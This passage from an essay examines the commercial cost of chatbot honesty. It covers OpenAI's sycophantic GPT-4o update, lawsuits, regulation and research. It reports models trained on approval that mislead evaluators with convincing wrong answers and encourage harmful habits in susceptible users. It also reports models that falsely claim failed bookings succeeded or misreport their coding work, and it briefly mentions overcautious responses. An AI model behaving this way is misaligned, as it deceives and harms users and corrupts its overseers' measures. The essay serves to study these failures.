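Weekly user totals can also hide a fall in daily use, which OpenAI wanted to raise. If 100 people each use ChatGPT four days a week, about 57 of them use it on an average day. If they drop to an average of 3.8 days, the daily figure falls to about 54, a loss of about 5%, while the weekly total is still 100. A less flattering chatbot may well have this effect, since people would still need it for work but might stop using it for company.

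More use does not necessarily mean more profit either. When a free user chats for hours about his feelings, OpenAI pays for the computing and the user pays nothing. The Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year, after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, and that subscriber cancellations remained a challenge.

Anthropic's popularity with businesses offers some support for a negative alignment tax. Nolan attributes it to the company's coding tools and reputation for safety, and the four Claude models in Meta's experiment were among the least likely to agree inappropriately with users. A company can therefore win valuable customers with a model that rarely flatters them. But those customers mostly wanted working code, so Anthropic's success with them is little evidence of whether people who want personal advice would accept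 the same honesty.

OpenAI had unusual reasons to worry about growth. By late 2025 it had made $1.4 trillion of commitments for data centres and chips, according to the Journal. Quartz (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, warned that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. A company in that position will be much less willing to give up a few percent of its daily users than one with money to spare.

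### The lawsuits

Flattery also exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, which usage figures don't measure. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died sued the company for wrongful death. By November it faced five wrongful-death suits. In early February 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 cases over deaths or severe mental health crises among ChatGPT users. By October private plaintiffs had filed dozens of suits.

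Many of these cases concern GPT-4o, which the victims' lawyers allege put engagement and long conversations ahead of safety. In a suit filed in October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o helped her plan to stop taking her medication and praised her for refusing a blood test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents base one argument on OpenAI's Model Spec. The Spec bars ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text, a rule users can't override, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a strict limit and should have built one for medication. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the woman had used a model it has since discontinued. The company had not yet answered the suit in court.

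Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other users' mental health.

State governments also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, the eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people to plan violence. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, came closest to naming sycophancy, alleging "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails" in a press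 release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026).

The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the allegations are unproven in court and that the states want civil penalties, damages, changes to how ChatGPT works and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, including parental controls, reminders to take a break and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

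Causation will be hard to prove. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill for other reasons. OpenAI and some others say it is unclear how much AI contributes and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. A support group called the Human Line Project had collected 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots by February 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o. People brought these cases to the group themselves, and GPT-4o was the most widely used model for much of the period, so the count isn't evidence that it was more dangerous than its rivals.

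OpenAI's admissions are stronger evidence than the complaints. Besides what it admitted about the April update and GPT-4o's failure to recognise some delusions, it has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. These admissions don't make OpenAI liable for any particular death, but they make it harder to argue that the risk was imaginary.

The lawsuits might also answer questions that former technologists at US regulators raised in the *Tech Brief* in July 2025: who approved the April update, what OpenAI knew about sycophancy beforehand, and what its internal reports contained. Plaintiffs can demand such internal documents. If a court makes them public, outsiders may learn how much more often people returned to the flattering version.

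### Regulators and new laws

Regulators were questioning chatbot developers before the eight states sued. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, especially for effects on children, and how they make money from users' engagement. The order contained no allegation that any of them had broken the law. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other developers about sycophantic and delusional outputs and asked for independent audits.

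California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users in crisis and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These measures focus on children and emergencies, where the harm is most serious and easiest to recognise. A developer could comply fully with the law and still sell a sycophantic chatbot, such as one that tells an adult that a bad business plan is brilliant.

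### Whether the costs arrive in time

Legal costs will change a release decision only if the company expects them to exceed what it gains from flattery. The states' claims against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, give some idea of how large those costs could be, though the reported amounts differ widely. Platformer reports that similar consumer-protection claims won $942 million from Meta. The summary of Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, which covers the same suits, refers to an $18 billion Meta settlement over children's safety. The figures may come from different cases.

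The size of a penalty affects whether it deters a company from flattering its users. If an imaginary company earns $20 billion a year, and a year of flattery raises its revenue by 5%, it gains $1 billion but may have to pay a penalty three years later. At a discount rate of 20% a year, which is reasonable for a risky business, a penalty of $942 million is worth $545 million today, so the company would choose flattery even if it were certain to be caught. A penalty of $18 billion is worth $10.4 billion today, and would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was above about one in ten.

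Real companies can't make this calculation with any confidence. They don't know how courts will treat chatbots, and only part of any penalty would be due to flattery. The states also allege that ChatGPT helped people plan violence, and a company could be liable for that even if its chatbot were blunt and honest. Whatever the real amounts, the example shows why the states' demand for profits could matter, since a company that has to hand over what it earned from the harmed users gains nothing from having kept them engaged.

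OpenAI learnt about the benefits of flattery much sooner than about its drawbacks. The A/B test of the April 2025 update took at most a few weeks. Staff could see on internal dashboards how much GPT-4o added to daily user numbers, and executives praised it at company meetings. The parents of the California teenager sued four months after the release, and the eight states sued almost 18 months after it. Most people who approve an update will have moved on to several later ones by the time a court decides whether it was negligent.

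Bad publicity works faster, and it made OpenAI withdraw the April update within two days. The Journal reports that the company's earlier code orange, declared after the withdrawal, was about sycophancy, and that the company put more resources into the problem. In August, publicity had the opposite effect, when complaints about a colder model led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o within a week. Users notice at once when they lose a flattering companion, but they may not notice when it has misled them.

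The existing suits will probably make developers more careful with teenagers and people in crisis, because a single case can involve terrible harm for which the company can be held responsible. OpenAI has already routed some sensitive conversations to safer models, added parental controls and begun to estimate users' ages. Such measures reduce a company's legal risk with little loss of approval from users in everyday conversations. A developer deciding on a release today faces little legal risk from ordinary flattery, because the man with the weak business plan is unlikely to sue, and his loss is too small and too hard to trace for a regulator to notice.

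## Whether the cost grows as models become more capable

The public noticed the April 2025 update within days because its flattery was absurd. A more capable model might please people in ways they can't detect, so nobody would complain, cancel a subscription or sue. An honest developer would then compete with a product whose faults customers can't see, which could raise the commercial cost of honesty. That cost could also fall if developers get better at recognising good answers and customers increasingly pay for work they can check.

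Early research on sycophancy doesn't settle whether the cost grows with capability. According to Williams, Carroll and colleagues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), the 2022 work by Perez and colleagues that gave the Perez test its name showed that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and gave some evidence that RLHF contributes. They add that it was still unclear how much of the tendency came from reinforcement learning. The Duke and Yale study later found a good deal of it already present before any fine-tuning. Users can often spot a chatbot that repeats their opinions, but two experiments from 2024 studied faults that are harder to see.

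### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with standard RLHF and then checked whether people could still judge their answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The team knew the right answers, so they could compare how often a model was correct with how often people thought it was.

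The team trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

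Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' mistakes, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
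|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators whose pay depended on being right did worse than chance after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the programs than before RLHF, so they hadn't stopped trying.

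The question-answering model already made up evidence before training, and after training its evidence was more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model wrote more tangled code after training. Evaluators found the code hard to read, so they had to test it, and some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

A developer who relied on approval would have recorded an improvement of 6 to 14 points when the model had barely improved. A competing model that was equally accurate but made mistakes that were easy to see would have scored lower by the same margin. This is a positive alignment tax on approval that arises without flattery.

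However, the evaluators had only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour. They could only skim, so they resembled hurried users more than careful ones. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human judgment, although it agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with one another. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. So the reward caused the problem, and a developer with a better one could avoid it.

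### Harm aimed at a few users

Williams and colleagues studied training on user feedback five months before OpenAI did something similar in its April update. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down by other language models playing the users.

In some conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use. In others, they were unsure whether to try something harmful, asked about politics, or wanted to book a trip with a tool that failed without their knowledge. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

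The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad answers, so it isn't surprising that the model learnt to give bad answers. Their next experiment is more informative. In the conversations about harmful habits, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learnt to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged their habits, while still giving the other 98% sound advice.

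The sensible majority of users did not protect the rest, because the reward formula applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals what kind of person is asking, training can favour a different answer for each kind of person. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful advice, but 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 24 million people.

Average scores can miss harmful behaviour that affects only a few susceptible users. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. An A/B test has the same weakness, because harm to one user in 50 would hardly change the overall figures. If those users liked the advice, overall satisfaction would rise slightly.

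The remedies worked only partly. When safety examples made up up to three-quarters of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, although the models did better on standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data was somewhat more effective. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip.

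Later evidence from deployed models supports only parts of this. Meta's test with heart reactions confirmed that training on users' approval quickly changes a chatbot's personality, but mostly the chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye too often. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, all 14 models agreed more readily when they had a profile of the user, so finished models do adapt their agreement to the person asking. Neither study found a model that singled out vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues saw the same problem in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model, but they never tested real users. Their results show that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does.

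### Whether newer models flatter less

Newer models are less sycophantic by their developers' measures. OpenAI reported a large fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and Anthropic reported similar progress with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, presumably needlessly discouraging ones, which would fit the complaints about Haiku 4.5's pushback. The company also says that Sonnet 5 is less well aligned overall than its more capable Opus and Mythos models, so among its recent models, the more capable ones have behaved better.

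The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several related faults. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as a claim to have checked something, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often. Astra also did better in simulated conversations about emotional reliance and made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes.

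These results matter because a false report that the work is finished pleases the user until he finds out it is false, much like the lie about the booking. But a model could report its work truthfully and still praise a bad business plan. The improvement also may not last, since OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding it more deceptive than its predecessor.

Outside measurements are less consistent. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend across 54 models, while Isley and colleagues found that three models from 2026 showed no deference on their test of personal disputes. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a leaderboard from April 2026, lists sycophancy rates of 53% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-4o, the opposite of the trend OpenAI reports. If each model faced 100 test cases, as the title suggests, the 19-point gap has a margin of error of about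 13 points. One small test doesn't outweigh OpenAI's figures, but it suggests that the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy measured.

Developers have probably reduced the forms of flattery that they test for and train against. Test scores are weaker evidence about subtler forms, because some models in Williams and colleagues' experiments improved on the tests while continuing to behave harmfully.

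### How persuasive models have become

A model can please people undetected only if it is good enough at influencing them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this ability in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

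Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The lead was still about 4 points after the debaters had studied and practised against the AI that beat them. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to Claude gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

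The advantage seems to come from making more claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learnt as much from false claims as from true ones.

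The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the study measures their ability to persuade, not sycophancy. But it shows a weakness that training on approval could exploit. If people feel equally well informed by true and false claims, their ratings won't penalise the false ones, and a model can raise its score by saying more.

The study also gives some reason for optimism, because participants in the charity experiment found the AI more enjoyable and empathetic to talk to than the human fundraisers, even though it was pressing them to give money. People can evidently enjoy a chatbot that doesn't only tell them what they want to hear. But the comparison was with human fundraisers, and participants might have liked a flattering chatbot more than either.

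The AI systems' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. However, a ChatGPT user may come back every day, and the study didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

### If users lose the ability to check

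The pessimistic extrapolation is that models' ability to produce answers that look right will grow faster than people's ability to check them. Approval would then become a worse measure of whether an answer helped. This assumes that developers keep training models, or choosing which to release, based on ratings from people who can't check the answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this would affect the alignment tax. Suppose users approve of 70% of honest answers, 80% of flattering answers when they don't notice the flattery, and 20% of flattering answers when they do.

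| Share of flattery that users notice | Approval of flattering answers | Approval lost by being honest (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −20 |
| One-sixth | 70% | 0 |
| 5% | 77% | 7 |
| None | 80% | 10 |

When flattery is crude, an honest model easily outcompetes a flattering one, and the alignment tax is negative. The honest model starts to lose once users notice less than a sixth of the flattery. The April 2025 backlash may show that clumsy flattery is bad for business, but it can't show that subtler flattery would be.

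But the tax in this example never exceeds 10 points, which is how much people prefer unnoticed flattery to honesty. For the tax to keep growing, models would also have to become better at pleasing people. Naveed and Fain's experiment provides some evidence of a limit, since chatbots told to flatter were no more popular than the default one. But a model that had learnt from millions of ratings what each user likes might please users more than one following a short instruction.

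The harm to users has no such limit. As people trust chatbots with larger decisions, an unnoticed error can do them more harm, even if the developer's advantage from flattery stays at 10 points. The gap between approval and benefit could therefore widen without the developer giving up any more by being honest.

### If honesty becomes easier to reward

The optimistic extrapolation is that honesty becomes an advantage as models become more capable. One reason is that more capable models have more factual knowledge, and high confidence in the facts gives a model some protection from a biased reward. This protection helps least with personal advice.

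Developers may also replace users' ratings with better judgments from experts or automated graders. Wen and colleagues' result with true correctness shows how much a better reward can help. Graders can also correct for known weaknesses. OpenAI's tests of health advice deduct points for long answers, because length can raise a score without making the advice more useful. After this adjustment, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on the test for clinicians' questions and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Astra's answers were also slightly shorter. Sheer volume has less influence on this kind of grader than it had on Hackenburg and colleagues' participants.

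However, an automated grader has to detect what the user missed. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, language models could recognise open encouragement of harmful habits but often overlooked the subtler steering in the booking and advice conversations. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with ordinary RLHF. Both the graders and the models they have to check are much stronger today than in 2024.

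Better graders make it easier to train an honest model, but they don't make users prefer it. If an A/B test still favours the flattering version, an excellent grader only lets the company measure how much honesty it would give up by releasing that version.

Users' preferences can change when they can check the results of a task, as in programming, because their approval then depends largely on whether the work is good. Honesty becomes more valuable to developers as they earn more from such tasks.

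This would make chatbots honest in general only if honesty learnt on checkable tasks carried over to conversations about a marriage or a business plan. The Duke and Yale study offers little support for that. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both became more likely to side with users on the Perez test during the training stage that mostly rewards checkably correct answers. Rewarding correct mathematics evidently doesn't make models candid about opinions by itself. But these are small models and the training wasn't meant to reduce sycophancy, so a developer who aimed for both accuracy and candour might succeed.

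The alignment tax could therefore fall for coding assistants and rise for companions and advisers in the same year, even at the same company. To find out, a developer would have to measure both user approval and benefit to users in the same conversations over several generations of models. Sycophancy scores aren't enough on their own, because they measure how often a model flatters its users but don't show how much those users would miss the flattery.
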